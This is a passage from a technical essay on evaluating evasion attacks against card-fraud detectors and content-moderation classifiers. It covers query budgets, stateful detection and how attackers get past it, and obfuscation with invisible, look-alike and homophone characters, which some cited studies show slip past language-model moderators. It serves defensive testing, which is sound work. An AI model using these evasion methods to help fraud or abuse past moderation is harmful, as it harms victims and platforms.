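Suppose the server fails just after the attacker's tenth flagged query on 34 of the 136 frauds that haven't yet passed. The other 102 searches continue, and 30 of them succeed by the fiftieth flagged query, which makes 54 evasions with the 24 early successes. Counting the interrupted searches as failures gives 54 ÷ 160, or 34%, which is too low. Dropping them gives 54 ÷ 126, or 43%, which is too high because it removes only frauds that had already been flagged ten times.

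The Kaplan-Meier method uses each search for as long as it lasted. After ten flagged queries, 136 ÷ 160 of the frauds are still undisguised, and 72 ÷ 102 of those remain so up to fifty. Multiplying the two gives 60%, so the evasion rate is 40%. This works only if the interruptions are unrelated to how hard a fraud is to disguise. If the attacker gives up because a fraud looks hopeless, or runs out of cards, the search is a failure at that budget, not a censored observation.

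A search that reaches the limit of 50 queries without success is a failure at 50, but it is censored for any larger budget. Dang and colleagues label files that haven't evaded detection after 2,500 queries "non-evadable". That is reasonable for counting at that limit but shouldn't be taken literally, because the same files might evade detection with 5,000.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will assist with illicit tasks, uses similar methods. It records which attempted strategy first succeeds on each task, and assigns an infinite waiting time if none does. It then reports the area under the resulting success curve. Two attacks that both reach 40% by the limit can have very different areas if one gets most of its successes early, and that attack would cost a fraudster much less.

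On the credit card applications, Kazoom and colleagues report an average of exactly ten iterations for seven of the eight models they list. Ten was also the limit, so practically every run on those seven reached it, and the average can't show when the attack first succeeded.

#### Random seeds and paired comparisons

Most attacks make random choices, so a second run on the same frauds will give a different number of evasions. According to the MLCommons benchmark, randomness in the model and in the scoring can also change the success rate, and a single rate may reflect only one of an attack's many possible settings.

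Suppose five runs evade detection on 58, 61, 64, 67 and 70 of the 160 frauds. The average evasion rate is 40%, and the spread shows how much the rate depends on the attacker's luck. Treating the runs as 320 successes in 800 independent trials would wrongly shrink the interval to 37% to 43%, because there are still only 160 frauds. Counting a fraud as evaded if any run succeeded would overstate the rate, as it does when combining different attacks, because five runs can use up to 250 flagged queries instead of 50.

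A comparison of two attacks is more precise when both are run on the same frauds. *GRAPE* (2026), which develops a query-efficient search method, reports the number of queries to the first success and the success rate at each budget. It pairs the methods run by run and applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of the differences.

#### Weighting by value

Weighting each fraud by its value can change the evasion rate a great deal. Suppose 128 of the 160 detected frauds are worth $50 and 32 are worth $550, so that the average is still $150. If 64 of them get through, the evasion rate by number is 40%. If 60 of those are small and 4 are large, the attacker takes $5,200 of the $24,000 at stake, or 22%. If 40 are small and 24 are large, the attacker takes $15,200, or 63%.

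If a $550 fraud passes only after the attacker reduces it to $300, it counts as $300 in the numerator and $550 in the denominator.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data. All of them measured how often the attack worked, but only one measured success by the money a bank lost. Eighteen addressed the attack's efficiency, mostly by its running time, and the review found no standard measure. Zeng and colleagues say that future versions of tests like theirs should use budgets based on money and profit.

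### Errors and how to spot them

Infeasible payments counted as successes and running averages mistaken for current rates can both distort the results. Several other errors are just as easy to make:

- The tester counts frauds that the detector never caught as evasions. In the example this turns 40% into 52%. The curve gives it away, because it starts at 20% when the attacker has made no queries.
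- A median hides the failures. The median that Debenedetti and colleagues use, for example, doesn't show how the harder half of the images fared. In the fraud example, the median number of flagged queries over all 160 frauds is somewhere between 50 and 200. It would be the same whether the 64 remaining frauds needed 201 queries or could never pass. A median without a count of failures beside it is the warning sign.
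- Warm-up queries go uncounted. If the attacker had spent 500 flagged queries training a surrogate before the test began, the extra $1,000 would turn the $640 profit into a $360 loss. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) avoids this by stating a budget of 150,000 queries for its whole attack on image classifiers, including the preparation. A tester can catch missing queries by comparing the attacker's log with the detector's own.
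- Plain persistence looks like skill. If an unaltered fraud has a 2% chance of passing each time, perhaps because the system sometimes times out and approves, then ten retries succeed 18% of the time. That beats the 15% in the example. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends giving the unaltered request as many chances as the attack gets, and the same control works for payments.
- The simulated attacker ignores the defence. Only 19 of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues tested their attack against any defence, and 15 of those tried just one. A low evasion rate is suspicious if the log shows the attacker repeating behaviour that the defence blocks every time, such as ten attempts a minute against a limit on speed.
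- The tester treats frauds from one campaign as independent. Suppose the 160 frauds come from 20 campaigns of eight, and outcomes within a campaign have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then carries as much information as about 36 independent frauds (160 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5)), and the interval around 40% widens from 33–48% to about 26–56%. The sign is that successes come in blocks, with nearly all of one campaign getting through and almost none of another. Resampling whole campaigns instead of single frauds gives a more honest interval, and adding new campaigns improves the estimate more than adding frauds from the old ones.

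## Testing whether a defence raises the attacker's cost

To test whether a defence makes fraud less worthwhile, a tester measures the attacker's best profit without the defence and then with it, letting the attacker change tactics in response. A lower evasion rate isn't enough proof, because the attacker may have another way to earn as much. The tester also adds up what the defence costs honest customers.

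In the earlier example with 160 detected frauds, the attacker did best by giving up on each fraud after 10 flagged queries, which cost $2 each. Suppose the shop now demands phone verification after every flagged payment, which costs the attacker another $1 each time. An attacker who still gives up after 10 flagged queries loses money, but one who gives up after two may not. The last column assumes that 8 frauds pass before the attacker gives up, each after one flagged query.

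| | No defence | Defence, same tactics | Defence, new tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged queries allowed per fraud | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Evasions, of 160 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| Total flagged queries | 1,480 | 1,480 | 312 |
| Profit | +$640 | −$840 | +$264 |

The defence cuts the attacker's best profit by a little over half, but a tester who stopped at the middle column would wrongly conclude that it had made probing unprofitable. It prevents 16 evasions, worth $2,400, but doesn't stop the 40 frauds that passed without any probing. If the shop wrongly flags 4,997 honest payments over the same period, as in the first threshold example, the defence pays for itself only when each unnecessary verification costs less than about 48 cents.

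### Stateful detection

A limit on attempts per card is a simple kind of stateful detection, which looks for attacks in the sequence of queries instead of judging each query alone. More complex versions look for similar queries, since most searches along a decision boundary submit many near-copies of one input.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence like this for an image classifier. The service stores each account's recent queries. When a new image arrives, the service finds the 50 stored images most like it and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account. A neural network measures the distance, because a slightly rotated copy of an image can differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

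The service clears its stored queries after each detection, so it can detect an attack at most once every 51 queries. Two standard attacks came very close to that maximum, with 288 detections in about 14,700 queries and 6,377 in about 325,000. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence. The best one disguised each query before sending it, needed about 13,400 queries and triggered 97 detections. These are averages for successful runs, and 24% of runs failed, so an attacker would lose more than 97 accounts per success.

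They also estimated the time and money an attacker would need to avoid detection altogether on a single account, assuming the attacker knows which queries would trigger it. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait out that period 97 times, which takes over a year. If the service instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending random images. That takes about 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500 at the price Google then charged for image recognition, compared with about $20 without the defence.

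The defence raises the cost much less if the attacker can buy accounts. At the 26-cent average for a US phone verification, 97 accounts cost $25, which brings the whole attack to about $45. The defence multiplies the cost by 75 for an attacker with one account, but only by a little over two for one who can replace accounts cheaply. Comparing queries across all accounts, as a later system called Blacklight does, would remove the advantage of replacing accounts.

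The 2019 defence needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so the thirty-card fraudster, with a budget of 48 queries, would never trigger it. It also cannot detect someone who searches offline on a surrogate model and submits only the finished fraud. Chen and colleagues suggest covering that gap by also training the classifier on attacks built against other models. In their test, this cut one offline attack's success rate from 74% to 14%, but the error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

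Similarity checks also catch honest users who repeat themselves. On a payment system, these would include people who buy the same groceries every week or retry a declined card. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, add a second stage to address this. The first stage picks out groups of similar queries, and the second tests whether the classifier's score for each query (its "soft label") depends on earlier scores. An attacker's scores tend to drift, because each query builds on the last verdict. Stills from a security camera are just as similar, but their scores show no such pattern. A bank could run this check without showing customers the scores.

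Lee and colleagues tried the method on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones from each of two image datasets. It flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight also caught every attack, but on one dataset it flagged 197 of the 200 harmless sequences made up of near-identical images. In a separate test on a mixed stream of images, the new method's false positive rate reached 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight. A 6% rate would still be unusable for payments, because it would flag 60,000 honest customers per million to catch at most 680 frauds. Ordinary shopping probably contains fewer near-duplicates than the test stream did, but nobody has measured this.

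The new method needed 20 queries on average to identify an attack on one dataset and 45 on the other, so it might catch the thirty-card fraudster, though perhaps only near the end. Adaptive attackers have weakened earlier defences that rely on query similarity. An adaptive attacker never beat the new method in a test on 20 images from each dataset, but with so few images, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 16%. The test also covered only the first stage, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries to hide the drift in the scores.

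### Giving the attacker less feedback

If a service blocks an account immediately, the attacker learns which query triggered the block. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits about the similarity check from each blocked account. If the service waits to block until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits but gets up to twice as many queries from each account. The best attack would then need about 49 accounts instead of 97. With a finer schedule, with each blocking point 10% later than the last, it would need about 88. However, the guaranteed limit for this schedule is 6.7 bits, which is above the 5.6 bits estimated for immediate blocking, so it isn't clear that the schedule hides anything.

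Delay costs a shop much more than an image service, because each extra query may be a theft. A fraudster who gets two $150 payments through per day could take $2,100 between weekly rounds of blocks. A shop that ships physical goods can avoid most of this loss by appearing to accept the order and cancelling it before dispatch. The fraudster gets nothing and learns of the failure late, but honest customers whose orders the shop cancels by mistake also find out late.

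Vague decline messages raise the fraudster's cost by making the verdict noisier. In the earlier search for a single limit, unrelated failures raised that cost from $33 to about $235. If the message identified those failures, the fraudster could ignore them and find the limit for about $95 by repeatedly halving the search range. Vague messages also prevent an honest customer with an expired card from knowing what to fix.

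Some defences distort the scores the attacker sees. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) changes the reported margin, which is the lead of the predicted label over the next most likely one, without changing the label. An attack normally succeeds by pushing this margin down to zero. With the settings used to illustrate the method, true margins of 4.4, 3.6 and 2.8 appear as about 5.5, 1.3 and 4.4. An attacker who moves from 3.6 to 2.8 has made progress but sees the margin rise from about 1.3 to 4.4, and will probably discard the change.

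This has no effect on an attacker who sees only verdicts, as *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledges, so it wouldn't help against a thief at a checkout. It could help where a criminal can see scores, for example by controlling a merchant account. The study also shows why the test needs an attacker who adapts to the defence. An earlier defence of the same type kept a classifier 61.7% accurate under a standard attack, but only 41.5% once the attacker alternated between following the score down and up.

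Randomising the threshold can reduce how much a fraudster gains from each card. Suppose a shop accepts orders from new devices up to a fixed $500. A fraudster who knows this orders $500 each time. If the shop instead draws the limit at random between $400 and $600, a $500 order passes only half the time, so a fraudster with one attempt per card does best to order $400, which always passes. If honest orders are spread evenly between $400 and $600, the shop declines half of them under either rule. The random limit therefore gives the same fraud protection as a fixed $400 limit without declining more honest orders than a fixed $500 limit.

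The benefit disappears if the shop draws a new limit for every attempt and declines are cheap. If each try costs the fraudster $2 and each decline costs $15, he can keep submitting a $540 order until it passes and clear about $498 on average, the same as under the fixed limit. The shop should instead keep one limit per device, so that the fraudster needs a new device to get a new limit.

### Charging for suspicion

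A platform that sells something to the attacker can also raise the attacker's costs by charging more for it. In November 2025, Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters that, according to internal documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. If Meta is less certain but still considers the advertiser a likely scammer, it charges higher ad rates. Advertisers compete for space in auctions, and Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* explains that these "penalty bids" make suspected scammers pay more to win.

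The argument for a surcharge is that it does less damage than a ban when the suspicion is wrong. But a 95% threshold for banning makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does at least 19 times as much harm as letting a scammer continue at the higher price. That ratio seems high for a small advertiser who can appeal, given that the scammer may be stealing people's savings.

The main objection is that the platform earns from the fraud. Consider a scam campaign that takes $1,500 from victims and needs $1,000 of ads, leaving $500 for the scammer. A 40% surcharge leaves $100, so the campaign still runs. The victims lose as much as before and the platform earns $400 more. A 60% surcharge would stop the campaign, but the platform would lose the $1,400 it would earn at 40%. Its revenue from this scammer is highest when the surcharge is just too small to deter. In a real auction this conflict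 of interest is weaker, because another advertiser would usually buy the space, though perhaps for less.

The reported figures suggest that this conflict matters. Horwitz and Tham cite a late 2024 document that puts Meta's revenue from "higher risk" scam ads at about $7 billion a year. Reuters also reported that a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. An attacker can treat these flag and strike counts as budgets of flagged queries, with the largest budgets going to the biggest spenders.

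The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a document that appeared to bar anti-fraud teams from measures costing more than 0.15% of revenue. By the complaint's figures, that limit would be roughly $240 million a year, or about 3% of the $7 billion. Rhode Island's attorney general has filed a similar suit. Meta replied that scams are bad for its business and that the suit ignores its work against them (Biometric Update, *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*).

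The objection is strong, but it applies to who keeps the money and who sets the price, not to charging itself. A deposit that the platform returns if no complaints arrive would cost honest advertisers little and leave the platform with less to gain. With either a surcharge or a deposit, a tester should measure victims' losses, because surcharge revenue can rise while the fraud continues.

A surcharge doesn't raise a fraudster's costs when the card is stolen, because the fraudster pays it with the cardholder's money. The shop has to require something the fraudster must supply, such as time, a verified phone number or another device.

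### Changing the model

Melo and colleagues at Feedzai used adversarial training on a dataset with about 34 million online card payments. They started with an ordinary fraud model. They then repeatedly sampled known frauds, searched for affordable changes that lowered each one's score, and continued training the model on the altered frauds, still labelled as fraud. They stopped when the model no longer improved on a separate set of attacked payments.

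Performance here means how well the model separated fraud from genuine payments while flagging at most 1% of the genuine ones. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

Training against stronger attacks didn't always give a better model. A model trained without card switches did best against small changes. The defender therefore has to guess which attacks will come, just as they have to guess the attacker's objective. The simulated fraudster could also see the model's scores, so the 30% may overstate what adversarial training would save in practice. The study doesn't report the fraudster's profit.

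Amazon updates its defences continuously. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that combines the scores of several risk models and adjusts the weight of each one whenever it learns whether an order was fraudulent. Fraudsters poke around for gaps, so their orders tend to cluster just inside the decision boundary. FraudFox therefore gives more weight to orders near the boundary:

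weight = β·e^(−α·D)

where D is the order's distance from the boundary, and α and β are settings that the operator chooses.

The boundary itself comes from a comparison of costs that includes honest customers. Let v be the value of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the value lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. The system passes an order if its probability of fraud is below

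(v·m + c + f) ÷ (v·(m + d) + f)

With a 10% margin, a 90% loss, a $5 investigation cost and a $10 annoyance cost, the limit is 22.7% for a $100 order and 11.4% for a $1,000 order. It never falls below 10%, however expensive the order, so a fraudster who could keep the estimated probability under 10% could order anything.

This happens because the formula leaves out the profit from honest orders sent to an investigator. If those orders still ship, the limit becomes (c + f) ÷ (v·d + f), which is 15% for the $100 order and 1.6% for the $1,000 order. Butler and colleagues say that their formula simplifies the actual system, so Amazon's orders may not have this gap, but anyone copying the formula should check for it.

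FraudFox is in production, and a graph shows lower losses after its introduction. But the graph gives no figures, and the study includes no test with a simulated attacker. The study is good evidence that the approach works at scale, but it doesn't show how much the approach costs fraudsters.

Fast updates matter mainly because they limit how often a fraudster can reuse a pattern. In the earlier example, the best profit was $49,280 when each pattern worked six times and $640 when it worked once. A gang that uses a pattern twice a day would get six uses if the system reacts in three days and one if it reacts in half a day. A system that learns only from chargebacks would be far too slow, however quickly it updates.

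### When both sides respond

A defence can change whether fraudsters attack, which affects whether the defence is worth having. Game theory is a way to find choices that neither side would want to change after learning the other's.

Suppose a bank can run its standard model, which accepts 40% of a fraudster's disguised frauds, or a hardened one, which accepts 5%. Each accepted fraud costs the bank $150, and the fraudster has the usual gain of $150, failure cost of $15 and attempt cost of $2. The hardened model also turns away honest customers, which costs the bank $20 for every fraud the fraudster might attempt. Each cell gives the bank's result first and the fraudster's second.

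| | Fraudster attacks | Fraudster stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | −$60, +$49 | $0, $0 |
| Hardened model | −$27.50, −$8.75 | −$20, $0 |

No cell is stable. If the bank hardens the model, the fraudster stays away, so the bank would then prefer to switch back to the standard model, and the fraudster would return. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The bank uses the standard model about 15.2% of the time, which brings the average acceptance rate to the fraudster's break-even point of 10.3%. The fraudster attacks 38.1% of the time. On average, the bank then loses $22.86 and the fraudster makes nothing.

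The bank can do better by committing to a policy that fraudsters can learn about. If it uses the standard model 15% of the time, an attack loses the fraudster about 9 cents on average, so a rational fraudster doesn't attack. The bank then pays $17, compared with $20 for always using the hardened model. This works only if fraudsters can't tell which model is running. Because a 9-cent loss is such a small deterrent, a cautious bank would use the standard model less often.

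Keeping the standard model can also be the best choice. If hardening it cost more than $52.50 in lost honest business per attempted fraud, the bank would do better with the standard model even if the gang always attacked.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analyse the same kind of game for image classifiers. When the two models cost the same to run and all errors are equally bad, hardening is worthwhile only if the share of altered inputs is above

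accuracy lost on ordinary inputs ÷ (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs + accuracy gained on altered ones)

In the main example, this is about 17%. The rule weights both kinds of error equally, but a missed fraud usually costs more than a wrongly flagged payment. Fraud makes up far less than 1% of payments, so applying the rule literally would mean that no bank should ever harden a model.

The rule is more useful when applied to frauds alone, with the share of genuine payments flagged held fixed. Adversarial training reduced the Feedzai model's performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, but avoided a drop of about 30% under moderate attack. By this rule, the training would be worthwhile if fraudsters disguise more than about 12% to 19% of their frauds. This is a rough estimate because Feedzai's performance measure isn't accuracy.

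Samsinger and colleagues also argue that rational attackers will nearly always attack, because they lose almost nothing if they fail. That is plausible for someone sending images to a website, but not for a fraudster who loses a card when an attack fails.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any possible classifier and find that it should choose randomly among a small number of thresholds. Each threshold applies to how much the attack would earn rather than how unusual it looks. In their model, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught but incurs a detection cost, such as losing the chance to commit future frauds. This assumption fits systems that score a payment only after approving it.

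The thresholds have to raise the probability of detecting larger frauds by just enough to cancel the extra gain. If detection costs the attacker $500, a $200 fraud needs a detection probability 20 percentage points higher than a $100 fraud, because the extra $100 is a fifth of $500. A $250 fraud needs another 10 points. The attacker responds by copying normal behaviour, but only the patterns that pay best.

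To set these probabilities, the defender must know what each fraud is worth to the attacker and how much detection costs the attacker. If detection costs only $250, because stolen cards have become cheaper, a 20-point rise in the probability of detection takes away $50 of the extra $100, and the attacker will prefer the larger fraud. A tester can check for this by running the simulated attacker against the same mix of thresholds at several detection costs.

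## How obfuscation attacks on content moderation differ

Social networks, comment sections and messaging services run classifiers to detect content their rules forbid, such as abuse, scams and medical misinformation. People who want to post it anyway use obfuscation, which means altering the form of content so that a moderation system misses it but its audience still understands it. Researchers often call obfuscation "algospeak" when it targets the moderation software on social media.

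A disguised post has to get past a classifier and still be understood by people, while a disguised payment only has to get past a classifier. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) treats evasion and comprehension as conflicting goals, because heavier disguise tends to make a post harder for people to understand as well as harder for classifiers to detect.

### Kinds of obfuscation

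Altered spelling is the oldest kind of obfuscation. The poster swaps, repeats or separates letters, replaces some with numbers or symbols, or runs words together. The effective changes depend on the writing system. Korean groups several letters into each syllable block and Chinese characters contain smaller parts, so posters can disguise words in ways that English doesn't allow.

Look-alike and invisible characters make the text on screen differ from the text the software stores. A Cyrillic letter, for example, can look identical to a Latin one but have a different code. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) adds control codes that display characters in a different order from the stored one, and codes that delete a character from the display but leave it in the data.

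Coded vocabulary gives a word, number or emoji a second meaning. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these codes and altered spellings into 11 mechanisms, including similar sounds, abbreviation, metaphor and translation. One expression can combine several mechanisms.

When text is in an image, a moderation system must find and read the words before it can classify them. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) tests moderation software by changing the font, the layout or the picture around a toxic sentence. Because the words stay the same, the classification should too, so the tester can count every change from "toxic" to "harmless" as an error without labelling the altered images.

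The last kind edits the image, video or audio itself, as in the attack on a commercial nudity detector described earlier. Videos that promote eating disorders can also carry their message in a picture or sound that only insiders understand, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026). A filter that checks only captions can't detect these messages.

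### Point by point against fraud

| | Fraud probing | Obfuscation | Effect on the budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Money from each payment | Readers reached | The gain depends on audience size |
| Who must accept it | The classifier | The classifier and the readers | Unreadable versions leave the feasible set |
| Failed attempt | Often costs a card | Often costs seconds | Time or accounts set the limit, not cards |
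| Reuse | Mostly within one gang | Anyone who sees the trick can copy it | Many people share the cost of one search |
| Practice | Needs live payments or bank data | Public classifiers are available | Offline tests need their own count |
| What breaks the rules | The cardholder can usually say | People disagree | The evasion rate depends on the labels |

The first three rows change the break-even formula. Let r be the number of people a post reaches if it stays up, u the share of them who understand it, and v what each of those is worth to the poster. The gain is then r·u·v, and posting pays if the chance of passing is

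p > (a + f) ÷ (r·u·v + f)

Suppose a post from a new account reaches 2,000 people, half of them understand it, and each of those who do is worth a cent to the poster, for a gain of $10. A US phone verification costs 26 cents on average, so at seven violations per account, a failure costs just under 4 cents. If writing the post costs another cent, the poster breaks even when 0.5% of attempts pass, compared with 10.3% for the card thief.

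If a post from an established account with a large following reaches 100,000 people, the poster gains $500. But if the account took $500 of work to build and seven violations destroy it, each failure costs about $71. The break-even success rate then rises to 12.5%, slightly higher than the card thief's.

Pricing v is harder than pricing a stolen payment because many people post for a cause or for amusement. A tester who can't justify a figure can report the number of readers reached per attempt instead. Platforms also sometimes show a post to fewer people without removing it, which gives the poster a noisy signal because low reader numbers may mean either suppression or a dull post.

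### One search, many users

A fraud gang that finds a gap in a detector has good reason to keep it secret, because every extra user brings the fix closer. A disguise for content is visible as soon as someone uses it, so others can copy it. Suppose one person makes 500 flagged posts before finding a disguise that works. At seven violations per account, that uses up 72 accounts, which cost about $19. If 1,000 people copy the disguise, the search costs about 2 cents per user. In the fraud example, raising the number of uses from one to six was enough to make 200 flagged queries per fraud the most profitable of the three limits. With thousands of uses, it makes sense to search for much longer.

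Copying can also help more readers understand the message, because they learn what the code means, but moderators learn it too. A tester can model this by letting simulated attackers share a list of successful disguises and giving each entry a lifetime, after which the classifier is assumed to detect it.

Public classifiers reduce the cost further. When Google and its partner Jigsaw launched Perspective, which scores how "toxic" a comment is, they put up a page where anyone could type a phrase and see its score. A poster could practise there without risking an account. Boucher and colleagues searched for disguises by testing 32 candidates per round for at most ten rounds, or roughly 320 checks per sentence. If each check were a flagged post, a search of that length would use up 46 accounts, worth about $12, whereas an offline search uses only computer time.

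The platform may run a different model from the one the poster practised on. Boucher and colleagues found that disguises built against Google's translation service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa. This is some evidence that disguises transfer between models, but a translator isn't a moderator, so a tester still has to submit the finished posts to the platform itself.

### Where the policy line is disputed

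Nobody can settle whether a joke is hateful the way a cardholder can normally settle whether a payment was theirs. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran five hate-speech classifiers on tweets that human raters had called offensive but not hateful. Four of the five labelled 60% to 77% of the tweets hateful. The fifth did better only because it didn't recognise, on average, over 40% of the words in each tweet. Adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its Perspective toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

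People who disguise text to evade moderation are sometimes more justified than those enforcing the rules. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites a 2015 study of Chinese activists who replaced censored keywords on the social network Weibo with words that sound the same. This is technically the same attack as disguising a slur, so whether a high evasion rate is bad depends on whether one accepts the rule that the classifier enforces.

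Where a policy draws the line also affects the evasion rate. Suppose a strict policy flags 100 posts and disguises get 32 of them through, a rate of 32%. If a narrower policy would have allowed 40 of the 100 even undisguised, including 20 of the 32, its evasion rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. A tester should have several people label each post and report the rate under both policies.

### Cases that resemble fraud

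Scam advertisers want money and have to pay for each campaign, so the original budget model fits them well. But they still need readers who trust what they see. The scam campaign in the earlier example took $1,500 from victims and spent $1,000 on ads, so a disguise that put off more than a third of the victims would make it lose money. With a 40% surcharge on ads, which Meta's pricing can impose on suspected scammers, the campaign would lose money if the disguise put off more than one victim in 15.

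That favours disguises that readers can't see. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign in which criminals got malicious links past Microsoft's email protection by putting invisible characters inside them. Such characters only work if they survive delivery. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked this for text messages and found that invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

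For these attackers, a tester should price messages, accounts and lost victims, and count money taken instead of views.

### Early tests on toxicity classifiers

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine phrases from Perspective's own demonstration page and misspelled the offensive words or inserted punctuation into them. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. An edit that worked on a word in one phrase tended to work on the same word in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of edits and reuse them with little further searching. The nine phrases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate an evasion rate.

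The same edits had mostly stopped working when Gröndahl and colleagues tried them about 18 months later, with eight of the nine phrases scoring 0.53 or higher. They then removed the spaces between words and added one friendly word, which lowered every phrase's score to 0.37 or less. Perspective labelled anything under 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic".

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested six simple attacks on seven published classifiers. The combined attack cut the F1 score, which balances missed hate speech against false alarms, to practically zero for the five classifiers that take whole words as input. The scores of the two that take sequences of characters fell only from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, presumably because fragments of the original words survive. The researchers argue from research on reading that people can still follow the altered text, but they didn't test this with readers.

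Boucher and colleagues avoided that problem by making changes people can't see. They disguised 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions with up to five changes each and submitted them to a classifier published by IBM. Look-alike characters and codes that reorder or delete text cut its performance by as much as 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the software discarded them before the text reached the model. The attacker had unlimited queries and could see the classifier's scores. In a separate test on a different language task, though, hiding the scores reduced the best success rate only from 80.0% to 79.6%.

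Commercial systems were still vulnerable three years later. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), altered text reduced the detectors' accuracy by 10 to 45 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation service got 50.8% right on text with look-alike characters, about what guessing would achieve.

### Language models as moderators

Language models encode far more information about slang and context than those classifiers did. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested how much this helps. They took 2,533 toxic Chinese sentences, disguised the offensive words in eight ways, and asked nine models whether each version was toxic. The table shows four of the models and the share of toxic sentences each detected.

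| Model | Undisguised, Chinese instructions | Disguised, Chinese instructions | Disguised, English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 70% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 73% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 60% | 44% |
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 86% | 69% |

With Chinese instructions, disguising the sentences lowered DeepSeek-V3's detection rate by about 23 points. Averaged over the eight disguises, at least 28% of the sentences it first detected must therefore have evaded it. For GPT-4o, writing the instructions in English lowered detection more than the disguises had. A platform that writes its moderation prompts in English for every market may therefore miss more content because of that choice than because of attackers' disguises.

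Replacing characters with others that sound the same was the most effective disguise, while switching to traditional Chinese characters often made detection slightly more likely. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the effect of the instructions is easy to check on any current model.

In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and distinguished altered characters from indirect wording. They trained a model to write abusive Chinese replies, trained it further to make the abuse less direct, then altered characters in its replies. An independent judge removed replies that weren't toxic. The table shows the share of the remaining replies that each system missed.

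| System | Abusive replies | More indirect | Indirect, with altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent moderation service | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| Baidu moderation service | 84% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 45% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 42% | 42% |

Altering characters added about one point on average, from 68.4% to 69.5%, while indirect wording added nearly nine. An attacker facing systems like these would therefore gain more from using sarcasm than from altering spelling.

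The systems already missed 59.5% before either step, however, so the headline figure of 69.5% is not an evasion rate. They also missed 52% to 60% of the toxic posts in five existing public datasets. Some of these misses probably reflect disagreement about where the policy line is. One of the study's examples of indirect abuse says that a man's keyboard is probably busier than his brain, and many moderators would leave that up. By the method used for fraud, the two steps together correspond to an evasion rate of about 25%, but this is a rough estimate because the first two columns describe different replies.

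Three raters with training in Chinese linguistics also scored the replies from 1 to 5. They rated replies with altered characters as more likely to evade moderation (4.05 versus 3.77) but less natural (3.59 versus 4.20). The loss of naturalness seems to outweigh the small gain in evasion.

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways at five strengths, which gave 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each version contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words. The reconstruction task stood in for human readers.

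When GPT-4o-mini both classified the sentences and reconstructed the originals, about 2.7 code words got half the sentences through (another table in the study gives 3.7). But its reconstructions had already dropped below half at 0.85 code words, so a reader without the key stops understanding the sentences well before the classifier stops flagging them. The model could usually recover the original words from simple respellings, but it still flagged over 80% of the sentences respelled at full strength.

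Fillies and colleagues assume that a poster picks the strength d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

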